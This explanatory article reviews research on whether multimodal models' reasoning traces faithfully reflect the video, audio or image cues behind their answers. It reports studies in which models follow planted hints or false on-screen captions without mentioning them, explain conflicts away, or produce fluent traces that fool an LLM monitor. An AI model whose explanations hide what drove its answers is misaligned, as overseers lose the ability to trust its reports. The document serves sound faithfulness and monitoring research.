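GPT-5.1 was less accurate on three still-image benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it did worse when asked to guess in 23 subject categories and better in five. Asadi and colleagues think that a model behaving as if it has an image draws on patterns in the benchmark that it ignores when it is told to guess. They didn't examine the model's internal workings, and the instruction to guess may instead have made it put less effort into its answers. Either way, a researcher who tells the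 model to guess could underestimate how many questions it can answer from the text alone.

One possible response is Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean method, which drops every question that at least one of the tested models answered correctly without the image. This left only about a quarter of the questions on each of the three benchmarks. But some of the dropped questions probably did need the image, because models can guess correctly. If three models guessed independently at random on MicroVQA, which has five options per question, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. Dropping lucky guesses also makes the remaining questions unusually hard for those same models, which may help explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on them, below the 20% expected from chance.

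### Relevant and irrelevant edits

Blanking out a modality disturbs the input in many ways, so a model may fail because the footage looks strange rather than because it has lost a cue. To address this, Rahman and colleagues moved important objects, reordered the frames, and hid or removed objects at particular moments. They compared the effects of these edits with the effects of changing details irrelevant to the task.

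The table gives the percentage-point changes in accuracy and in the Step Grounding Rate (SGR), their checker's score for verified claims, for the strongest and weakest of their eight models on STAR.

| Edit | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o SGR | CLIP-ViL accuracy | CLIP-ViL SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving key objects | −14.2 | −21.3 | −8.4 | −12.7 |
| Reordering frames | −17.4 | −24.2 | −11.2 | −15.8 |
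| Hiding or removing objects | −22.1 | −28.4 | −14.6 | −18.3 |
| Changing irrelevant details | −2.6 | −2.8 | −6.2 | −8.1 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22 points when the relevant objects were removed and by fewer than three when something else changed, which is good evidence that its answers depended on those objects. CLIP-ViL, a much smaller and older model, was affected less by the relevant edits and more by the irrelevant ones.

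Rahman and colleagues combine the SGR changes in a Visual Reliance Score:

$$\text{VRS} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{relevant}}\,/\,|P_{\text{relevant}}|}{\Delta_{\text{irrelevant}}\,/\,|P_{\text{irrelevant}}| + 0.01}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average drop in SGR, $|P|$ is the size of the edit, and the small constant prevents division by zero. The paper limits the score to between 0 and 10. GPT-4o scores 6.31 and CLIP-ViL 1.66. Dividing GPT-4o's average SGR drop for relevant edits by its drop for irrelevant ones gives 8.8. The published score also adjusts for edit size, but the paper doesn't report the sizes, so readers can't reproduce the score.

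A more basic problem with the score is that a large drop in SGR can be a sign of less reliance on the picture, depending on which footage the checker sees. Suppose a researcher edits Ben's clip so that he looks at Ana, and the checker sees the edited clip. A model that watches the clip will write that he looks at Ana, and the checker will mark this as supported, so SGR shouldn't fall. A model that ignores the clip will still write that he looks at the floor, and its SGR will fall. A drop shows more reliance only if the checker compares the new trace with the original footage. Rahman and colleagues don't make clear which version their checker used, so the accuracy figures are easier to interpret than the VRS.

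They also compared editing the video with paraphrasing the question. Editing the video lowered SGR by 18.2 points, while paraphrasing the question lowered it by 3.1, which they take as evidence that the reasoning depends on what the video shows. But accuracy fell by about eight points in both cases, so by that measure the answers were about as sensitive to the paraphrase as to the change in the scene.

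### Cues that can replace one another

Removing a cue can also fail to show that the model's answer depends on it. If Ben's voice and his gaze are each enough to suggest disappointment, muting the clip will leave the answer unchanged, and so will blurring his eyes. Each cue looks unimportant when tested alone, and only removing both would show that the answer depended on them.

*AV-EMO-Reasoning* (Zhou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study of emotion recognition, appears to provide an example. It tested three models on recordings of people in conversation. One condition replaced the speech with noise, and another combined the sound of one clip with the picture from a second clip in which the same speaker expressed the opposite emotion. The table shows emotion accuracy, then how often the models followed the sound or the picture when the two conflicted.

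| Model | Accuracy, sound and picture (%) | Accuracy, speech replaced by noise (%) | Followed the sound (%) | Followed the picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 72 | 77 | 67 | 3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77 | 79 | 64 | 11 |

When sound and picture disagreed, all three models usually followed the sound, so they seem to have relied on speech when it was available. The noise test didn't reveal this, because no model did worse without speech. The conflict test doesn't show whether the models followed the tone or the words, because the substituted soundtrack changed both.

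Accuracy may also be misleading here. In artificial single-turn dialogues, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose from 71% to 85% when noise replaced the speech. With the original speech, its average F1 across the four emotions was only 0.24, which is low for a model that is right 71% of the time. This suggests that one emotion was much more common than the others. If noise made the model choose that emotion more often, its accuracy could rise without any better understanding of the face.

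Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing questions for which neither the sound nor the picture is enough alone. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *OmniReasoning* that such questions are rare in existing tests. Qwen3.5-Plus, working without sound, scored between 45% and 69% on four benchmarks meant to test sound and picture together. To produce their own questions, they test a model on each candidate with the text alone, the sound alone, the picture alone, and both sound and picture. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly with both and gets wrong in every other condition. In one of these, a spoken age and a date on a calendar together reveal when someone was born.

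On the resulting benchmark's questions about events within a video, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 17.2% without sound when it was given answer options and 8.7% when it wasn't. Lin and colleagues also counted every question that a model solved with either the sound alone or the picture alone. Accuracy with both was still 9.9 to 26.7 percentage points higher than that combined total, across three models and both question formats. The models must have combined the two kinds of evidence to answer these additional questions.

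Lin and colleagues' training method uses a measure that can distinguish cues that work together from cues that can replace one another. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token when it has an audio clue ($A$), a visual clue ($V$), both ($AV$) or neither ($\varnothing$):

$$S = \ell_{AV} - \ell_A - \ell_V + \ell_\varnothing$$

Suppose the token is "disappointed" and its probability is 0.1 with neither clue and 0.9 with both. If either clue alone raises it to 0.8, $S$ is −1.96, because each clue can largely replace the other. If either alone raises it only to 0.15, $S$ is 1.39, because the clues raise the probability much more together than separately. Lin and colleagues add written clues to the prompt and leave the video intact, but researchers could do the same calculation after removing cues from the footage. Testing every combination would take eight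 runs for three cues and 32 for five.

### Removing only the cited cue

A test of a stated reason should change the cue the model cited and as little else as possible. Muting Ben's whole clip changes too much, because it also removes his words and Ana's news. Silencing only his reply would keep her news but still remove the words "that's great" along with the tone. The narrowest edit would replace his reply with the same words, spoken at the same moment in a livelier voice.

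Some video studies come close to testing whether the evidence a model cites mattered. Rahman and colleagues hid objects at particular moments, but they chose objects that mattered to the task, not ones the model had mentioned. Wang and colleagues pixelated objects that human annotators had marked as evidence. Meng and colleagues deleted the frames nearest to the timestamps the model cited, but deleting random frames gave too similar a result to show whether the cited frames mattered. A stronger test would remove the whole event the model cited.

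Comparing cited frames with random ones is an important part of that design, because any edit can upset a model. For Ben, a suitable control would be to re-record one of Ana's sentences in a different tone, using the same software and changing about the same amount of sound. Suppose the model sees each version 20 times, with these invented results:

| Version of the clip | Says Ben's tone is flat | Answers "disappointed" |
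|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 18 |
| Ben's reply in a lively voice | 2 | 9 |
| Ana's sentence in a different voice | 16 | 17 |

The claim about Ben's tone clearly depends on his voice, since it nearly disappears when only the voice changes. The answer also depends on his voice, but less strongly, because the model still calls him disappointed in nearly half of the runs, presumably because of his gaze. A lively voice is also evidence that he is pleased, so this edit tests whether the model responds to his tone, not whether it needed the flat tone to reach its answer. Removing the tone but keeping the words, for instance by replacing his spoken reply with a subtitle, would better test whether the model needed the flat tone, but it may rarely have seen clips like that.

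## What the written reasoning can leave out

Removing a cited cue can show whether the answer depended on it, but not whether something missing from the trace influenced the answer. Suppose someone adds a caption to Ben's clip that reads "Ben is heartbroken". The model writes that he looks at the floor and that his tone is flat, and it answers "disappointed". Both cues are in the video, a person would cite them too, and they support the answer. But if a caption reading "Ben is thrilled" would have changed the answer to "pleased", then the caption decided the answer and the trace omits it.

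### Planting an influence

Researchers can look for such omissions by asking a question twice, the second time with an added cue that points to a wrong option. If the answer changes to that option, they check whether the explanation mentions the cue. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of test well known. It showed that cues such as a suggested answer could change a language model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

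Because answers vary from run to run, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, sample ten responses to each version and calculate the total effect:

$$TE = \Pr(\text{suggested answer} \mid \text{cue}) - \Pr(\text{suggested answer} \mid \text{no cue})$$

If the model called Ben "pleased" in seven of ten runs with the "thrilled" caption and in one of ten without it, the effect would be 0.6.

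Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight language models, which anyone can download. These models write a long "thinking" text before the answer that the user sees. Young planted six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked solution, and examined 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the hint is mentioned | Share of responses |
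|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

These figures are approximate. Some of the models would have given the same wrong answer without the hint. Young also detected mentions by searching for keywords. These included ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which a long text may contain for other reasons, and the search would miss a paraphrased mention. The kind of hint made a large difference. Of the responses that matched a professor's opinion, only 2.4% did not mention it anywhere.

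### Cues in images

Models seem to mention cues in images less often than cues in text. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked vision-language models which of two marked objects in a photograph was closer to the camera (*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*). The text cues included a written hint and asterisks around one option, and the image cues included a hint printed on the picture and a thicker box around one object. Most of the models almost never mentioned a cue that had changed their answer. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason mentioned such cues much more often, but they still mentioned image cues less often than text cues.

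Those reasoning models were also less likely to mention a cue when it pointed to the correct answer. Anyone who checks only the traces behind wrong answers can miss cues that helped the model.

Sometimes a reasoning trace contains signs of an influence that the model doesn't mention. In one example, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, but concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call such traces "inconsistent" and suggest using them as a warning sign.

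A model that mentions a misleading cue may be no better at resisting it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 pictures where it had correctly named a polygon's colour. When marks on the image indicated a wrong colour, the model chose that colour 44 times, and 40 of those explanations did not mention the marks. When a written hint also indicated that colour, the model chose it 49 times, but only six explanations mentioned neither cue.

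By one measure the explanations had become far more open, although the answers were slightly worse. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the text, three only the marks and five both. A single score for "mentions the cue" would not show that most of them left out the visual cue. Asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't help it resist them. On 40 of the pictures, the number of unacknowledged errors fell from six to zero, but the model still chose the endorsed colour 39 times.

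Newer proprietary models gave mixed results in small samples. GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity, and never mentioned them in its explanations. It did not follow the cues on any of the 48 questions about recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues on 20 of 42 polygon pictures and acknowledged them every time.

### When fluent reasoning hides the source

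Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested how easily another model, the monitor, could detect such an influence from the trace. They used mathematics problems shown entirely in an image, so the only relevant text in the prompt was a misleading hint. One version of the monitor was told that there might be a hint and judged whether it had influenced the reasoning. The other judged only whether the model had relied mainly on the text or the image.

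For models trained to reason at length, the monitor did better when it was told to look for a hint. Otherwise, it often classified their long, coherent traces as visual reasoning. For models without this training, the monitor did better when it wasn't told, because their shorter traces more often contradicted the image. Someone reading an explanation of an ordinary video usually hasn't been told what to look for either.

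In a separate analysis of 18 models, the final answer often became the most probable one before the model wrote any reasoning, or within the first few steps. Later steps could correct mistakes, especially in models trained to reason, but more often reinforced the early choice. Some cues in a trace may therefore resemble the reasons people give after they have chosen.

A trace that omits one cue can still cite others that contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. For example, the caption about Ben might prompt the model to look for signs of sadness, so that it detects his flat voice and answers "disappointed". A trace that mentioned only the voice would be incomplete, but the voice would still have contributed to the answer.

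This is hard to confirm by editing the trace. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues. When the model continued from its original reasoning, it answered three correctly. When they replaced that reasoning with a trace written for the same image without cues, it answered 30 correctly. However, it answered 38 correctly when they inserted only the answer it had given without cues, and just one when they used the replacement trace with its answer removed. An answer can therefore change after such an edit simply because the new text supplies a different one.

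### Claims written on the video

Captions like the one in Ben's clip are common in online videos, and viewers often have good reason to trust them. Chen and colleagues found that a false caption in the prompt lowered the accuracy of all four audio-visual models they tested. In *VisualTrust*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the text in the video itself. Each video exists in three versions. The first has no added text, the second carries a true statement about the scene, and the third carries a false one. The two statements differ in a single visible fact, such as whether there are four people or three, and have the same design, position and timing.

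Each of the 5,063 multiple-choice questions asks about the recorded scene, and one wrong option matches the misleading claim. Zhu and colleagues call this option the "trap answer". They removed or reworded questions that a viewer could reasonably answer from the claim, and made sure that the text never covered the relevant evidence. Their main measure is the trap-flip rate:

$$\text{TFR} = \frac{\text{correct without a claim and trap answer with the misleading claim}}{\text{correct without a claim}}$$

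The table shows accuracy and trap-flip rates, in percent, for five of the 11 models and the average for all of them.

| Model | No claim | Accurate claim | Misleading claim | Trap-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 90.9 | 96.8 | 70.9 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.5 | 98.0 | 68.1 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.1 | 99.4 | 50.9 | 45.6 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 93.4 | 99.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
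| Gemma 4 26B | 78.6 | 97.2 | 38.2 | 52.7 |
| Average of all 11 | 90.1 | 98.5 | 51.9 | 42.8 |

Only 0.6% of the initially correct answers changed to a wrong option other than the trap, so the misleading text did more than confuse the models. Accurate claims almost never moved an answer to the trap, so the presence of text alone doesn't explain the changes. The trap-flip rate was highest, at 72%, for claims about whether an event happened or succeeded. It was 49% for claims about who did what to whom, and 8% for claims about a video's overall subject.

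Zhu and colleagues examined 600 traces from three models that had been shown misleading claims. For each model, they used 100 traces in which the answer flipped to the trap and 100 in which it stayed correct. GPT-5.5 labelled how each trace used the claim, without being told which group the trace came from. When the answer flipped, the trace cited the claim as evidence in all 100 cases for Qwen3.5-Plus, 99 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 75 for Seed 2.1 Pro. When the answer stayed correct, only four or five traces per model cited the claim as evidence, and most mentioned it and rejected it.

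The influence was therefore much more visible here than in most of the tests with cues in images, possibly because a caption looks like legitimate evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention explicit cues more often because relying on them seems reasonable.

Even when a trace mentions the claim, its visual details may not come from the video. In one clip, a man in green uses tongs to put a shellfish on a grill, but in the text, a woman in white does this. Qwen3.5-Plus first wrote that the man picked up the shellfish. After checking the text again, it described the woman taking the tongs and placing the shellfish on the grill, which she never does in the clip. A reader who saw only that last description would assume it came from the video.

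In 138 of the 300 traces with flipped answers, the model noted a conflict between the claim and other evidence, and in 119 of those it explained the conflict away. In one case, a phone showed an alarm set for 07:05, but the caption gave the time as 07:04. Qwen3.5-Plus reasoned that the alarm had started at 07:04 and was still ringing a minute later.

Hiding the text worked much better than asking the model to reconsider. On 500 videos with misleading claims, Qwen3.5-Plus was right 49.4% of the time, and 54.6% after reviewing its own answer. Zhu and colleagues built a system in which separate runs of the same model look for conflicting evidence, choose what to hide and answer from the edited video. Its accuracy was 85.2%, but only 52.4% when it did the same checks and left the video unedited.

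The analysis of traces covers only misleading claims. Accurate claims also changed answers, raising average accuracy by more than eight points, but it isn't known how often the explanations for those correct answers cited the text rather than the scene alone.

### What a probe can show

If a trace can leave out an influence, researchers may find signs of it inside the model. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which changes from one layer to the next. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these numbers. The simplest kind is linear:

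$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.

Researchers could train a probe on a model's activations to tell flat voices from lively ones. If the probe worked on new clips, that would suggest the activations contain information about tone, but the model might still not use that information when it answers. If people with flat voices also tended to look sad in the training clips, the probe might have learned to detect sad expressions instead.

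Models often describe images they never received. Building on that finding, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, used probes to predict whether a model would have given much the same response without the image. They asked the models about still images, mostly medical or academic.

Ben-Levi and colleagues labeled each example by running the model with and without the image. They counted it as a "mirage" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the word counts. They counted it as a "non-mirage" if the model, without the image, responded that it couldn't answer or was unsure. They left out the cases in between. They also rephrased each question four times and, where possible, paired a mirage with a non-mirage for the same image, so that the probe couldn't rely on the topic.

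The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. "Words only" is a classifier that received just the text of the response. The last column is a probe that used the difference between the activations with and without the image.

| Model and benchmark | Words only | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
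| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The linear probe clearly outperformed the words alone on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, but its lead was as small as one to three points elsewhere. The difference probe is much more accurate, but its task is easier because the label comes from comparing the same two runs. It may succeed partly by detecting that the model declined to answer in one of them.

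The label is also only an indirect, behavioural measure of whether the model used the image, since a model can use the image when it has it and guess the same answer when it doesn't. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they haven't tested whether the patterns they found affect the answers.

### Audio that the model can describe but doesn't use

Conversely, a model may have useful information and fail to use it. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can correctly report what they hear when asked directly, yet answer other questions as if they had not heard it. In Ben's case, a model might describe his voice as flat when asked about the sound, but still call him pleased because of his words.

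An and colleagues measured how closely the activations for each part of the input match those for the response. For an audio or video token with activations $\mathbf{h}_j$ and response tokens with activations $\mathbf{r}_k$, the score is the best match:

$$s_j = \max_k \cos(\mathbf{h}_j, \mathbf{r}_k)$$

Text tokens generally scored higher than audio and video tokens and received much more attention. When the team masked some of the audio and video tokens, the models could still report what was in the recording, whichever tokens were masked. But their answers to questions became much less accurate, especially when the masked tokens had high scores.

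The remedy was to have the model describe the sound or picture before answering, while keeping the original recording as input. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.7% on OmniBench and from 39.2% to 45.7% on WorldSense, two tests of combined audio and visual understanding. Replacing the recording with the description lowered performance.

This is good evidence that the models had usable information that didn't reach their direct answers. But the similarity score doesn't measure use, and describing a sound may be easier than reasoning about it. The result also means that an explanation can be right to omit a cue. If Ben's tone played no part in the answer, a trace that leaves it out is a more accurate account of how the model reached the answer than one that cites it.

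### Blocking and copying signals

Researchers have to change a model's internal information to find out whether it affects the output. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, mainly with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and 500 clips, half of which had the soundtrack of a different clip. They converted the activations for the audio into their most likely words and found terms such as "engine" and "keyboard". On the clips with swapped sound, these words scored 61.4% for covering the real sounds, while the model's written descriptions scored 23%. The comparison somewhat favours the activations, because a long list of words has more chances to include the right one.

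Selvakumar and colleagues then stopped the model from using the video or the audio in nine neighbouring layers as it generated words. When the sound had been swapped, blocking the audio in the final layers made descriptions of the sound up to about 50% worse. Blocking the video there made them about 50% better, so the picture had been interfering with what the model wrote about the sound. When the sound matched the video, blocking the audio made the descriptions only about 10% worse, because the model could infer most sounds from the picture.

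A model that receives sound can still cite sounds it hasn't used. In one study, a clip showed a helicopter while its soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child talking. The model described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct". Across the test clips, 85% of the words describing sounds were among the three most likely choices of a related model that received no audio. The study mainly covers sounds other than speech, so it can't show how these models treat tone of voice.

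Other studies apply similar methods to answers. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) blocks connections inside the same Qwen model and measures the relative change in the probability of its answer:

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

If blocking the audio lowered the probability of "disappointed" from 0.8 to 0.2, $\Delta p$ would be −0.75. The study also found that the amount of attention a model gives to part of its input does not reliably show where information flows.

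Researchers can also copy a model's internal activations from one run into another. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) runs a model with speech, then with silence, and then with silence plus one set of activations copied from the speech run. If the original answer returns, those activations contained enough information from the speech to produce it.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues studied answers that had followed a misleading image cue. They copied the model's activations from just before the answer into a separate, text-only prompt. In 13 cases where Qwen2.5-VL's explanation hadn't mentioned the cue, the probability of the wrong option was 46.5% with activations from the run with the cue and 20.7% with activations from the run without it. The cue therefore had a measurable effect inside the model that the explanation left out. But the copied activations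 may have carried only a preference for that option, so the result doesn't show that the model represented the cue as a reason.

All these experiments concern captions or final answers. Testing Ben's trace in the same way would require blocking or copying the signal for his voice and checking whether both the claim about his tone and the answer changed.

### Summaries and missing reasoning

Developers don't always show a model's full reasoning. When Balasubramanian and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini, they could get only a summary. Gemini's reasoning wasn't available, so they asked Gemini to include its reasoning in the answer. This written reasoning may not have matched the hidden version.

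When the reasoning text is a summary, it's harder to tell whether the model never mentioned something or the summary left it out. The Seed 2.1 Pro texts in the VisualTrust analysis were summaries, and 23 of the 100 with flipped answers didn't mention the on-screen claim, compared with one for Gemini and none for Qwen. In Young's results, when the thinking text mentioned the hint, the visible answer left it out 63% of the time, which suggests how much a reader can miss without the full text.

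Sometimes there may be no written reasoning to examine. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Researchers can ask such a model to explain its answer afterwards, but that explanation is new text written with the answer already in view. They can still alter the video and compare the answers, which requires only the input and output. Probing the model or blocking its internal signals requires access to its activations, which outside researchers usually have only for open-weight models.
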